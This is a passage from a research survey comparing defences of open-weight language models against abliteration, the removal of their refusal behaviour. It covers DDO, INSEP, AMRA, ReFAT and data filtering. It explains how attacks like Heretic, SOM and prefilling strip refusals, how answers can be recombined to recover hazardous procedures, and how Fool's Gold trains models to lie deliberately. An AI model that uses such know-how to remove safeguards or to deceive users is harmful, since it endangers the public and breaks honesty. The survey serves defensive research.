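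They train the bait to reduce a measure of how easily the two groups of prompts can be told apart:

F = ‖μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)‖² / (variance within harmful + variance within harmless)

If the averages are 4 apart and the two variances add up to 8, F is 2. Reducing the distance to 1 without changing the variances lowers F to about 0.13. A separate objective trains the recovery parts to restore the activations to their original values. The easiest way to meet that objective would be to remove the bait, so the researchers do not let the objective alter it.

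They attacked four models with Heretic and recorded the lowest refusal rate that any of its edits achieved. The table gives that rate without and with the defence, first for edits that barely changed the model's output on harmless prompts (KL divergence up to 0.10), then for edits within a much looser limit (up to 1.0).

| Model | Refusal (%), KL up to 0.10 | Refusal (%), KL up to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
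| Qwen3 4B | 46 → 78 | 5 → 60 |
| Qwen3 8B | 11 → 60 | 8 → 33 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 5 → 67 | 2 → 64 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3 → 82 | 0 → 59 |
| Average | 16.25 → 71.75 | 3.75 → 54.00 |

*Bait-and-Recover* treats the strict limit as the main test, on the grounds that edits within it preserve the model's normal behaviour. But Young found that first-token KL divergence is a poor guide to lost capability, so an attacker could exceed the limit and still end up with a capable model. The average of 54.00% is therefore at least as relevant as the 71.75%. The defence can also backfire under very strict limits. With a KL divergence of at most 0.05, Heretic reduced refusals to 78% in the defended Qwen3 4B but only to 97% in the original.

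The defence did little damage to the models' abilities. Scores on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, changed by at most about 0.2 points. The largest loss was 3.9 points, for Gemma 3 1B on an instruction-following test. The researchers did not try other ways of estimating the refusal direction, attack the models by fine-tuning, or compare their method with other defences.

### Cost and the problem of earlier copies

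One DDO run takes about two minutes on a single high-end graphics processor. The trained defences in the comparison took 30 to 450 times as long, at 1 to 15 hours each, though choosing DDO's settings for a model took up to 30 runs. Muhamed and colleagues argue that DDO is fast enough for hosting platforms and other distributors to apply to models they did not train, including the many fine-tuned versions that hobbyists publish.

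The tests of DDO assume that the attacker has the defended weights and knows about the defence, but does not fine-tune the model and has no copy from before the defence was applied. They therefore leave out harmful fine-tuning, which is also a cheap and well-known attack.

The second restriction rules out every model in these experiments, because the original Llama-3, Gemma and Qwen weights are already public and nobody can recall the copies. Someone who wants an unrestricted Llama-3 can abliterate the original or download an already abliterated version. The results therefore show only what these defences might do for a future model. Truong acknowledges this and recommends AMRA only to developers who have not yet released their weights.

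This weakens the argument for the defence based on its speed. A developer preparing a first release has already spent far more on training the model and could probably use a slower defence, especially if it withstands Heretic better. Platforms and distributors would benefit most from a two-minute edit, but the models they receive are often already public without the defence. The edit can give fine-tuned models some protection. If the creator publishes only the defended file, an attacker can still abliterate the public model it came from, but would lose whatever the fine-tuning had added.

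## INSEP and the comparison of seven defences

INSEP removes most of the signal that an attacker would measure in the activations, whereas DDO and AMRA leave a strong signal but try to make it misleading. Brugere and colleagues at JPMorgan Chase train a model until its activations for harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the estimated refusal direction, while it keeps refusing the harmful prompts and answering the rest. They also retrained six earlier defences and attacked all seven in the same way, in what they describe as the largest comparison of abliteration defences so far.

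### Making harmful and harmless prompts overlap

INSEP measures how far apart the two groups of prompts are along r̂, the direction of the difference in means. Each prompt has one number, its activation's component along r̂. The separability of the groups at a given layer is

d = (m_harmful − m_harmless)² / (v_harmful + v_harmless)

where m is a group's average component and v is its variance. If the averages are 3 apart and each group has a variance of 1, d is 9/2 = 4.5. If the averages are only 0.5 apart, d is 0.25/2 = 0.125, and the groups overlap heavily. Shrinking all the activations doesn't help. At a tenth of the size, the averages are 0.3 apart and the variances are 0.01, so d is still 4.5.

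*Bait-and-Recover* lowers a similar ratio at one layer and restores the signal at the next. INSEP measures d at every layer and, by default, reduces it at the layer where it is highest. It also recalculates r̂ for every batch of prompts, so the target changes as the model changes.

Overlap is easy to achieve if the model's behaviour doesn't matter, because methods for linear concept erasure can change activations so that no linear classifier detects a given concept. But a model needs some sign that a request is harmful to refuse it, and Brugere and colleagues argue that erasing the concept of harmfulness would also erase refusal, which is the attacker's goal.

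INSEP therefore trains the model to keep its behaviour while the groups move together. It minimises

L = λ_d d/d₀ + λ_r R + λ_c C + λ_p P

where d₀ is the separability before training and the λs are weights. R is large when the model gives a low probability to the original model's refusals of harmful prompts, and C does the same for the original model's answers to harmless prompts. P covers prefilling, and is large when the model fails to refuse after a compliant opening. The researchers leave out cases where the original model answered a harmful prompt or refused a harmless one, so the training does not reinforce those mistakes.

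To satisfy all four terms, the model has to represent refusal in a way that a difference between averages does not capture, such as a signal that is positive for some harmful prompts and negative for others. INSEP does not specify which representation the model should use. It trains a small set of additional weights for 150 steps and leaves the original weights fixed.

### Training on the prompts that are easiest to tell apart

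Average separability could be low even if some harmful prompts were still easy to separate from harmless ones. At each step, the training program therefore draws 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and keeps the 64 of each that are easiest to separate.

The program first chooses a direction along which to compare the harmful and harmless prompts. Activations usually have thousands of entries, so with only 256 prompts, some direction will perfectly separate any two groups, even randomly chosen ones. The program rescales the activations to even out their spread, then finds the direction along which the harmful prompts lie furthest from the harmless average, which gives each prompt a position on a line.

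There are about 10³⁷ ways to choose 64 prompts from the 128 in each group. Brugere and colleagues argue that the most separable set always consists of consecutive prompts on the line, which leaves 65 candidates per group and 65 × 65 = 4,225 pairs to check. Checking them all takes far less computing than running the prompts through the model once.

### What remains after the overlap

In Llama-3.2-1B, INSEP reduced the squared distance between the two averages at one layer from 5.06 to 0.05. The AUC, which here is the probability that a random harmful prompt has a larger component along r̂ than a random harmless one, fell from 0.997 to 0.488. Guessing would give 0.5.

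The two groups were still almost perfectly separable along another direction (AUC 0.999), but removing that direction did not help an attacker. On a harm scale from 0 to 1, the INSEP model scored 0.036 after this removal and 0.032 after ordinary abliteration. The undefended model scored 0.395 and 0.540 after the same two edits. The other direction already separated the prompts at the undefended model's first layer, before the model could have decided whether to refuse, so it probably reflects what the prompts are about. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that recognising harm and refusing are partly separate.

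INSEP was less secure when attackers measured the direction at other token positions. When they could choose both the layer and one of the last five positions, the highest harm score from three kinds of weight edit was 0.328, against 0.795 for the undefended model. Training INSEP on all five positions lowered INSEP's score to 0.133 but took 500 steps instead of 150.

### Seven defences under five attacks

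The comparison includes three earlier defences against abliteration. During training, ReFAT removes the refusal direction and ART simulates the weight edit. AMRA moves the refusal signal to a random alias. The other three defences have broader or different aims. Representation rerouting (RR), which Muhamed and colleagues call Circuit Breakers, distorts the model's representations of harmful requests. Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains the model to behave safely when its activations are altered, and Booster is meant to resist harmful fine-tuning.

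Brugere and colleagues applied the defences to eight chat models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. They used five attacks:

- **Ordinary abliteration** removes the difference in means.
- **Affine concept editing (ACE)** removes the same direction but adds an offset.
- **Self-organising-map ablation (SOM)** removes several directions fitted to different parts of the harmful group.
- **Heretic** searches for its own settings.
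- **Prefilling** leaves the weights alone.

Training and attacks both depend on which prompts the program happens to draw, so the researchers trained each defence three times on each model. They ran the first three attacks three times each against every trained version, and ran Heretic and prefilling once each. This gave 33 harm measurements for each defence on each model. Most earlier studies of these defences trained each one only once.

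### The composite score

A harm classifier rates gibberish as safe, so Brugere and colleagues combine harm with measures of quality:

composite = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU / original MMLU)

Harm is the average over the five attacks. The second factor uses only the worst of the three behaviour scores, so fluent text cannot make up for refusing harmless requests. The third is the share of the original MMLU score that the model keeps, with no credit for improvement. A perfect model would score 1, while a model that complies fully after every attack or never gives a usable answer would score 0.

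ART's harm scores on Qwen2.5-7B average 0.351 across the five attacks. Its worst behaviour score is 0.942, because it refuses 5.8% of harmless requests, and it keeps 99.4% of the original MMLU score. The composite is about 0.649 × 0.942 × 0.994, or 0.607 when calculated from the unrounded factors. The next table gives the same figures for all the defences on this model.

| Defence | Mean harm | Worst behaviour score | MMLU kept | Composite |
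|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.075 | 0.936 | 100% | 0.864 |
| ART | 0.351 | 0.942 | 99.4% | 0.607 |
| Booster | 0.382 | 0.949 | 94.0% | 0.551 |
| LAT | 0.355 | 0.833 | 99.1% | 0.517 |
| None | 0.504 | 0.949 | 100% | 0.471 |
| RR | 0.517 | 0.950 | 100% | 0.459 |
| AMRA | 0.063 | 0.527 | 84.8% | 0.416 |
| ReFAT | 0.696 | 0.961 | 100% | 0.291 |

The composite is the average for three trained versions, so it can differ slightly from the product of the other columns.

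AMRA has the lowest harm in the table but a lower composite than the undefended model. Only 54% of its replies were well-formed, only 53% answered the question, and it refused a third of harmless requests. The three AMRA versions also differed greatly, with a standard error of 0.197 on the composite. AMRA chooses its aliases at random, so some choices may damage the model much more than others. Truong had tested AMRA on only two models and had found a large drop in mathematics performance on one.

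Directness also matters because a model can respond safely to harmful requests but still dodge harmless questions. On Llama-3.2-1B, 163 of the ART model's 500 replies claimed not to understand a harmful request while offering to help. To check whether the model would then comply, the researchers asked it to continue or repeated the request. It never produced anything harmful, and in 159 cases it gave the same reply word for word. But it also dodged harmless questions, so its directness score was only 0.671.

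One weakness of the composite is that it appears to measure the defended model's quality before an attack but its harmfulness afterwards. An attack that reduces the model to gibberish would therefore count in the defence's favour. The researchers limit this problem by choosing edits that barely change the model's predictions on harmless prompts.

### Results across eight models

The next table gives results averaged over all the models. For the worst-case composite, Brugere and colleagues replaced average harm with the harm from the most successful attack on each model. The last column shows the number of models on which a defence had a lower mean composite than no defence.

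| Defence | Mean harm | Mean composite | Worst-case composite | Below no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 | 0 of 8 |
| RR | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 | 3 of 8 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 | 2 of 8 |
| LAT | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 | 2 of 8 |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 | 3 of 8 |
| None | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 | – |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 | 5 of 8 |
| AMRA | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 | 4 of 7 |

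(AMRA could not run on Phi-4, which combines matrices that AMRA edits separately.)

INSEP had the highest mean composite on every model and the highest worst-case composite on all but Mistral 7B, where RR scored 0.581 and INSEP 0.559. However, only 62% of that RR model's replies were coherent. INSEP's protection was weakest on Mistral, with harm between 0.23 and 0.37 under every attack.

The worst-case column is more relevant to released weights, because attackers can try every attack and keep whatever works. LAT had the lowest average harm of any defence under ACE (0.043) and prefilling (0.003), so a study that used only prefilling would have ranked it first. But it scored 0.436 under ordinary abliteration and 0.506 under Heretic.

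Some defences scored lower than having no defence because they broke the model. Booster reduced Mistral's coherence to 10% and its MMLU score to 27%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. LAT made Llama-3.2-1B refuse almost everything, and AMRA left Gemma 2 2B unable to answer most questions.

ReFAT's models wrote well and rarely refused harmless requests, but several attacks worked better on them than on the original models. On Phi-4, ordinary abliteration produced a harm score of 0.097 without a defence and 0.819 with ReFAT. Further training may sometimes make a model's existing refusals easier to remove. A version of INSEP trained only to preserve behaviour was also more vulnerable to SOM than the original Qwen2.5-7B (0.391 against 0.197).

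This does not mean that ReFAT makes a released model less safe overall. Heretic already reached 0.840 on the undefended Phi-4, so an attacker gains little if a second method also succeeds. By the worst-case composite, ReFAT was slightly better than no defence on seven of the eight models.

### A second set of retests

Muhamed and colleagues retested RR, LAT and ReFAT on six models when they developed DDO. They also had their own method to promote, but their figures provide a check on the other three. In each pair below, the first number is the percentage of attacks that succeed under standard ablation, and the second is the percentage of harmless XSTest requests that the model answers.

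| Model | None | RR | LAT | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 85.1 / 94.8 | 1.1 / 95.6 | 6.8 / 20.8 | 4.4 / 60.4 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 84.9 / 98.0 | 0.0 / 93.6 | 0.0 / 0.4 | 0.0 / 90.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.7 / 94.8 | 77.6 / 98.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 8.4 / 97.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.5 / 80.4 | 65.0 / 79.2 | 0.0 / 51.2 | 7.4 / 77.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 86.3 / 94.0 | 35.2 / 96.0 | 4.2 / 63.6 | 57.6 / 96.0 |
| GLM-4 9B | 87.0 / 96.8 | 6.5 / 96.0 | 59.2 / 84.4 | 52.9 / 95.6 |

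Across the two studies, RR's protection varied greatly between models. It nearly stopped ablation on Llama-3 and Yi but had almost no effect on Gemma 2. In Brugere and colleagues' tests, the RR versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B were about as easy to abliterate as the originals.

Both studies also found that LAT sometimes prevents harm by making the model useless. The Yi model trained with LAT answered almost none of the harmless requests and scored 1.00 out of 10 on MT-Bench, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, was the same as the original model's. This supports measuring behaviour directly, because MMLU did not detect the damage.

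The way LAT stores refusal may explain its weakness against abliteration. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas and Petrova, 2025) reports that LAT concentrates the refusal signal in Llama-2 7B. The LAT model resisted directions measured in other models better than models trained in two other ways did, but it was more vulnerable to directions measured in itself, which an attacker with the released weights would use.

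Results for ReFAT differ between the two studies. In Muhamed and colleagues' tests, it cut the success rate of standard ablation to below 10% on four of six models. In Brugere and colleagues' larger comparison, it raised average harm under ordinary abliteration from 0.455 to 0.643. Muhamed and colleagues used a published ReFAT model for Llama-3 and tried several settings on the other models, while Brugere and colleagues rebuilt the method from its description and mostly used the published settings. Coalson and Hong had also failed to reproduce ReFAT's results reliably, so the method may be sensitive to implementation details. The two studies' results are closer for Heretic, against which ReFAT helped only a little.

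Kuo and colleagues had likewise found that Booster left Llama-3.1 8B vulnerable to abliteration, which is unsurprising because Booster was designed against a different threat.

### Whether the comparison favours INSEP

Brugere and colleagues designed both the test and the score that rank their own method, INSEP, first. They gave most of the other defences the settings from the original papers or code, which may not suit every model. Booster's collapse on Mistral could reflect a poor setting more than a flaw in the method. ART's published learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step, was meant for training all the weights. The researchers say it is too low for the small set of additional weights they trained, but they raised it on only two of the eight models. INSEP still led on those two, by 0.23 and 0.26.

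A further search of 100 settings for each of five defences on Qwen2.5-7B gave best composite scores of 0.949 for INSEP, 0.763 for RR, 0.743 for AMRA, 0.730 for ART and 0.398 for ReFAT, each from a single training run. Better settings narrowed INSEP's lead over some of the other defences but did not eliminate it. Ordinary abliteration still produced a harm score of 0.824 on the RR model, but the composite obscures this because it averages in the low scores from four other attacks that barely worked.

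INSEP may also have an advantage on prefilling, because its training includes a term for prefilling. The main paper states that no rival has an equivalent, although an appendix notes that ART also trains on harmful openings. When prefilling is left out of the average, INSEP's mean composite score falls only from 0.799 to 0.789, compared with 0.540 for ART. On Mistral, ART then scores slightly higher than INSEP, at 0.621 to 0.615.

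But excluding the prefilling results still leaves INSEP with the benefit of training on prefilling, which evidently helps against weight edits as well. When the researchers dropped the prefilling term and retrained INSEP on Qwen2.5-7B, harm under ordinary abliteration rose from 0.052 to 0.270. INSEP's composite without the term was still 0.774, higher than any rival's with default settings.

The same set of experiments tested how much the idea of overlap contributes:

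| Version of INSEP | Composite | Harm, abliteration | Harm, Heretic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.878 | 0.052 | 0.076 |
| Random choice of prompts and layer | 0.856 | 0.110 | 0.066 |
| No separability term | 0.705 | 0.381 | 0.439 |
| No separability term and random choice | 0.692 | 0.430 | 0.381 |
| No term for answering harmless prompts | 0.486 | 0.030 | 0.063 |

Choosing the most separable prompts made little difference. Reducing separability mattered much more, and without it both weight edits in the table became several times as harmful. The version with neither feature still scored 0.692, compared with 0.471 for the undefended model. More than half of INSEP's improvement on this model therefore came from training it to preserve refusals, including after a compliant opening, rather than from making the prompts overlap. Without the term for harmless prompts, harm was very low because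 the model refused too much and often wrote gibberish.

INSEP raised over-refusal on all eight models, from an average of about 6% to 10%, and the rate doubled to 22% on Phi-4. MMLU scores fell by 3 to 4 points on Mistral and the three largest models. The benchmark does not test mathematics or programming, where earlier studies found that abliteration did the most damage.

### Attacks outside the ranking

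The attackers estimated the refusal direction from prompts that largely overlap INSEP's training data, since both sets come from AdvBench, BeaverTails, HarmBench and Alpaca, a general instruction set. An attacker using unfamiliar prompts might find a difference that the training had not removed. Brugere and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-1B with harmful prompts from CatQA, which was not in INSEP's training data. The AUC along the estimated direction rose to 0.65, so some of the difference returned, but harm was only 0.033, compared with 0.489 without a defence. The result is encouraging, though it covers one small model and one kind of attack.

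A more serious gap is that nobody has searched an INSEP-defended model for refusal directions based on their effects, as Wollschläger and colleagues did in ordinary models. Most of the attacks in the benchmark depend on the difference in means, which INSEP trains the model to hide, even though they measure the defended model again and Heretic tries many settings. A search by gradient descent doesn't need that difference. On Coalson and Hong's fail-closed Llama-3, a direction found by searching sometimes succeeded where the difference in means never did. INSEP might do better or worse against such a search, which Brugere and colleagues acknowledge they did not test.

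SOM provides a partial test of INSEP by removing several local directions that the separability term does not target. It was the strongest attack on INSEP for four of the eight models, but its average harm was still low, at 0.113. Muhamed and colleagues' adaptive attack, which repeatedly measures and removes directions, would be a harder test.

INSEP offers no meaningful protection against harmful fine-tuning. Brugere and colleagues report one fine-tuning test, on Llama-3.2-1B, but left it out of the ranking because it hardly distinguished the defences. After 100 steps of harmful training, the INSEP model had a harm score of 0.717, compared with 0.727 for the undefended model. The other six defences scored between 0.705 and 0.790, including Booster, which was designed for this threat, at 0.759. This matters to developers deciding whether to release a model, because someone who cannot abliterate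 the model can fine-tune it instead.

The ranking that puts INSEP first of seven defences also leaves out several strong competitors. It does not include DeepRefusal, extended-refusal fine-tuning, fail-closed alignment or RepBend, which did best against Heretic among the undamaged models in Muhamed and colleagues' comparison. DDO and *Bait-and-Recover* appeared too late to include.

No one appears to have published an independent replication of INSEP. The paper gives the algorithm and settings in detail, but Brugere and colleagues have not released the defended models or their expanded set of training prompts. Another team would have to rebuild both before it could attack the models.

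## Defences that do not depend on refusal

INSEP and most competing defences are designed to keep a model refusing after an attack. A developer can instead assume that someone will remove the refusals, and limit what the model can then provide. One option is to train the model to give false answers to hazardous requests once its refusals are gone. Another is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model can provide little of it.

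### False answers after abliteration

In *Fool's Gold*, Mark Russinovich of Microsoft describes models that behave normally as released but give false instructions after abliteration. The training aims for answers that look correct but contain one error that makes the procedure fail, such as a wrong quantity, temperature or order of steps. A bread recipe written this way might be correct except for an oven temperature of 60°C.

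Like ReFAT, the method removes the refusal direction during training, but it rewards a false answer instead of a refusal. Russinovich first abliterates the original model and collects its answers to hazardous requests that it used to refuse. The abliterated model then rewrites each answer with one critical detail changed, and automatic checks confirm the error and look for wording that might give it away. Training on the rewritten answers minimises

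L = −E[log P(false answer | hazardous request, direction ablated)] − E[log P(refusal | hazardous request)] + 2 E[KL(trained model ‖ original model) on harmless requests]

The first term trains the model to give false answers when the refusal signal is missing. The second preserves its refusals when the signal is present, and the third keeps its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

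After 300 steps, the model still gives many usable answers because training has not removed the correct details. In a second stage, Russinovich abliterates the current version of the model, samples 16 answers to each request and uses a judge model to assess them. Training then makes the flawed answers more likely and the usable ones less likely. This stage runs for several rounds and excludes flawed answers that contain telltale wording.

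Training can make a behaviour depend on abliteration. In a harmless experiment, Russinovich trained Qwen3 14B to begin certain replies with a fixed marker. When the refusal direction was ablated during training, the model gave the marker an average probability of 0.5% before abliteration and almost 100% afterwards. With ordinary training, the probability was 78% before abliteration and 0.1% afterwards.

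### Measuring truth as well as compliance

Russinovich measures correctness separately from compliance, because the abliterated models comply with nearly every request and a standard attack success rate would make this defence look useless. GPT-4.1 checks three to seven critical details in each answer and scores the weakest one. An answer has a fatal flaw if the procedure would fail as written and a layperson would not know why. Each attack uses a refusal direction measured in the defended model, and its results count only if it cuts refusals to 20% or less.

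The table gives the percentage of answers with a fatal flaw after abliteration, on hazardous requests that were not in the training data.

| Model | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 13.6 | 20.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 13.0 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 6.9 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 18.6 | 89.9 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 45.2 | 72.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.8 | 85.7 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 6.4 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 9.8 | 51.1 |

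Seven of the eight models passed the 40% threshold that Russinovich had set in advance. The smallest, Qwen3.5 9B, did not.

The automatic judge, GPT-4.1, probably overstates the improvement. A specialist in chemical and biological weapons reviewed 140 of the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts and reached a decision on 101. The specialist confirmed 86% of the fatal flaws the judge had reported, but found fatal flaws in 40% of the answers it had passed. Most of the missed flaws were in answers from undefended models, so those models were less reliable than the table suggests. Correcting for the judge's errors roughly halves the estimated improvement.

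The defence had a small effect on harmless use. Scores on GSM8K fell by 1 point at most, and the defended models refused hazardous requests about as often as the originals. On harmless requests, a measure of how much help the model withheld rose by between 0.6 and 9.2 percentage points. Even without an attack, the defended gpt-oss 20B also gave a specific wrong value 4 to 5 points more often than the original on questions about ordinary laboratory protocols, and a biologist using it would have no reason to suspect that a defence had caused the error.

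### Where the deception weakens

A model that gives mostly false answers can still reveal the truth over many attempts. By combining 64 answers to each request, Russinovich reconstructed a fully correct procedure for 2 of 24 requests on Qwen3 14B, 6 of 24 on Gemma 4 31B and 15 of 24 on Qwen3.5 27B. The last result is a serious failure of the defence, even though about half of that model's individual answers had a fatal flaw.

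Further training on another model's hazardous answers also weakened the defence. On Qwen3 14B, this training cut the share of answers with a fatal flaw from 83% to 30%. The model then stated 38% of the critical details correctly, up from 16%. An undefended model given the same training also reached 38%, so most of the recovered information probably came from the new data.

Training that added no hazardous information was less effective. Fine-tuning on harmless questions and answers reduced the share of fatally flawed answers to 42%, but it did so by making the answers vaguer rather than more accurate, and the model still stated only 16% of the critical details correctly. Reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance removed the refusals but left more than half of the answers fatally flawed, because a confident false answer earned the same reward as a true one.

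The defence has no effect on prompt jailbreaks, which leave the weights unedited. When jailbreak prompts got past the refusals of the defended Qwen3 14B, 19% of its answers had a fatal flaw, about the same as the original model's 20%. As with the decoys that protect refusal, an attacker who has a copy of the model from before the defence was applied can use that copy instead.

### Objections to deliberate falsehoods

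A false procedure can be more dangerous than a correct one, because someone who follows it may cause a fire or a toxic release. Russinovich found that 6.9% of the defended models' answers might increase the danger, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed answers from undefended models. He accepts that a failed answer is not necessarily safe, and says deployment would need stronger checks on the false answers than his study provides. He has not released any of the defended models.

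A developer could also use the same training to make a model mislead people under other conditions, for reasons unrelated to safety. Russinovich acknowledges this risk and publishes the training method together with ways to detect and measure the behaviour.

Legitimate users of abliterated models would get false answers too. For example, researchers who remove refusals to find out what a model knows could underestimate its abilities. Multiple-choice tests would be a better guide, because the defended models' scores on questions about hazardous knowledge did not fall. The effect also extends beyond chemical and biological weapons, the subject of the training. By a corrected measure, 84% of the defended Qwen3 14B's answers to other harmful requests that called for a procedure were fatally flawed, compared with 21% of the undefended model's.

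Russinovich proposes a notice in the model's documentation warning that edited copies may state falsehoods with confidence. Attackers could also read the notice, but it would not identify which answers were false. However, many people download edited copies from other uploaders, who may not pass the warning on.

An expert or a reliable second source could expose many of the errors. Russinovich excludes attackers who can supply the correct information themselves, because they already have what the defence is meant to withhold. He argues that checking takes everyone else a lot of work because any detail could be wrong. Even with a perfect checker for every value in 64 answers, the attack on Qwen3 14B recovered a correct procedure for only 42% of requests, because the correct value for some details never appeared.

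This reply is reasonable for a novice working alone, but less reasonable for someone who knows the field and only needs help filling a few gaps. Russinovich also did not test whether a second open model could act as the checker.

### Knowledge the model never learned

A false answer hides information that the model still has, but if a developer removes dangerous material from the pretraining data, the model may never learn it.

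Abliteration adds no information to the weights, so it cannot supply what such a model never learned. If a model does not know which of four laboratory methods works, removing its refusals will only make it guess. Abliteration had the same limit on programming tasks, where it made models more willing but not more able. Harmful fine-tuning is a greater threat to this defence because it can teach the model the missing material.

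O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the approach on models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted to remove specialised biology that might help someone develop a weapon. Their filter had two stages:

1. A program searched each document for terms on a list drawn from specialist papers, such as "pathogen", and flagged any document that contained at least two.
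2. A small language model read the flagged documents and decided which ones to remove.

Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the missing knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons. Always choosing the longest answer gave a score of 46%, when random guessing should give 25%, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each possible answer separately, without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models scored no better than chance.

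The study did not test abliteration, since the models had no chat training and therefore no trained refusals to remove. The closest test changed the models' activations to try to make them answer correctly. This raised scores on the multiple-choice questions but not when the models rated each answer separately, and the researchers suspect that this improved the models' guessing.

### How durable the ignorance is

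Earlier methods that suppress knowledge after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on specialist biology papers for 10,000 steps, using 305 million tokens, and the models still had less knowledge than the unfiltered model. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models.

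This resistance is large compared with other defences, but overcoming it costs little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of those fine-tuning runs would cost about $50 in computing. Finding suitable data may be the larger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the papers and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to produce, and that truly dangerous material would be harder to collect.

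Maiwald and colleagues trained models with up to 3 billion parameters to predict protein sequences, leaving viral proteins out of the training data. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, and the effect grew with model size. But the missing sequences were easy to get from a public database, and fine-tuning on them restored the lost performance for at most about $80.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of models by removing individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, so that a useful article with a few dangerous sentences could stay in. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about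 1/7,000 of the computing. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The token-filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, even though they knew less about medicine.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used some of the removed documents to make medical text less likely, taking one such training step after every 50 ordinary ones. In a model with 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed 2.1 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model's predictions of such text, about 20 times as many as after filtering alone. However, 2.1 million tokens is less than 1% of what O'Brien and colleagues used in their attacks. The method's advantage over token filtering on medical questions also disappeared by the end of a longer attack.

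A stricter filter on training data catches more dangerous text but also removes more useful text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes keeping the data but confining the dangerous knowledge to a small set of weights, which the developer then erases. In a model trained on Wikipedia, this method removed knowledge of biology with less damage to other knowledge than filtering caused.

It is unclear how well these defences work in the most capable open models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite a study that found filtering ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss. They suspect that the details of the filter matter a great deal, but developers rarely publish how much data they removed.

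### Information supplied in the prompt

Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. With the abstract, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the text, so the two defences complement each other. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

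The researchers argue that a filtered model given the right paper may add little, since anyone who can find the paper can read it, but this depends on how much explanation the reader needs. They designed the test questions to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract, so the test does not show whether a filtered model could help a novice with a paper they cannot follow alone.

### Safety-oriented pretraining

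Developers can use pretraining to influence how a model behaves as well as what it knows. The Safety Pretraining project released several versions of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, each trained with a different safety recipe. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) ablated a direction in each version and compared its replies to 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after ablation.

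The recipe that best preserved refusal kept only text that a classifier rated as safe, rewrote unsafe passages as educational ones, labelled harmful material with tags and added examples of refusals. This version refused most harmful prompts before and after ablation. The version with only safe and rewritten text refused the most before ablation but lost many of those refusals afterwards. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that combining measures spreads safety across more of the model's internal features.

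That conclusion is doubtful because the attack may have removed the wrong direction. According to the paper, the attack subtracted each group's own average from its activations and then took the direction along which the combined activations varied most. If the harmful activations are (5, 1) and (5, −1) and the harmless ones are (0, 1) and (0, −1), subtracting the averages leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1) in both groups. The direction of greatest variation is then (0, 1), whereas the difference in means lies along (1, 0).

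Agnihotri and colleagues report that ablation did not reduce Qwen3 14B's refusals at all, but after Russinovich's attack the same model refused only 11% to 17% of hazardous requests on two benchmarks. The versions that kept their refusals may therefore have faced a weak attack. There is also a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points either way, because each model was tested on 50 harmful prompts.

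### Dangerous knowledge and ordinary misconduct

Filtering training data suits harms that depend on rare, precise information, such as how to make a biological weapon, but is much less suited to fraud or harassment. To write a threatening message or a scam email, a model needs only the language skills it uses for ordinary correspondence, and it would keep those skills even if every example of a scam were removed from its training data.

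O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish knowledge from propensities, meaning tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. They suggest that filtering can prevent a model from acquiring knowledge but not propensities, because a model can show a propensity without learning any particular fact. Two earlier studies found that models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak. When O'Brien and colleagues tested models from the Safety Pretraining project, the filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

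*Fool's Gold* has the same limitation for a different reason. Its false answers depend on changing a detail that a procedure needs in order to work, and a persuasive message has no such detail. In Russinovich's tests, the defence made no difference to requests for persuasion.

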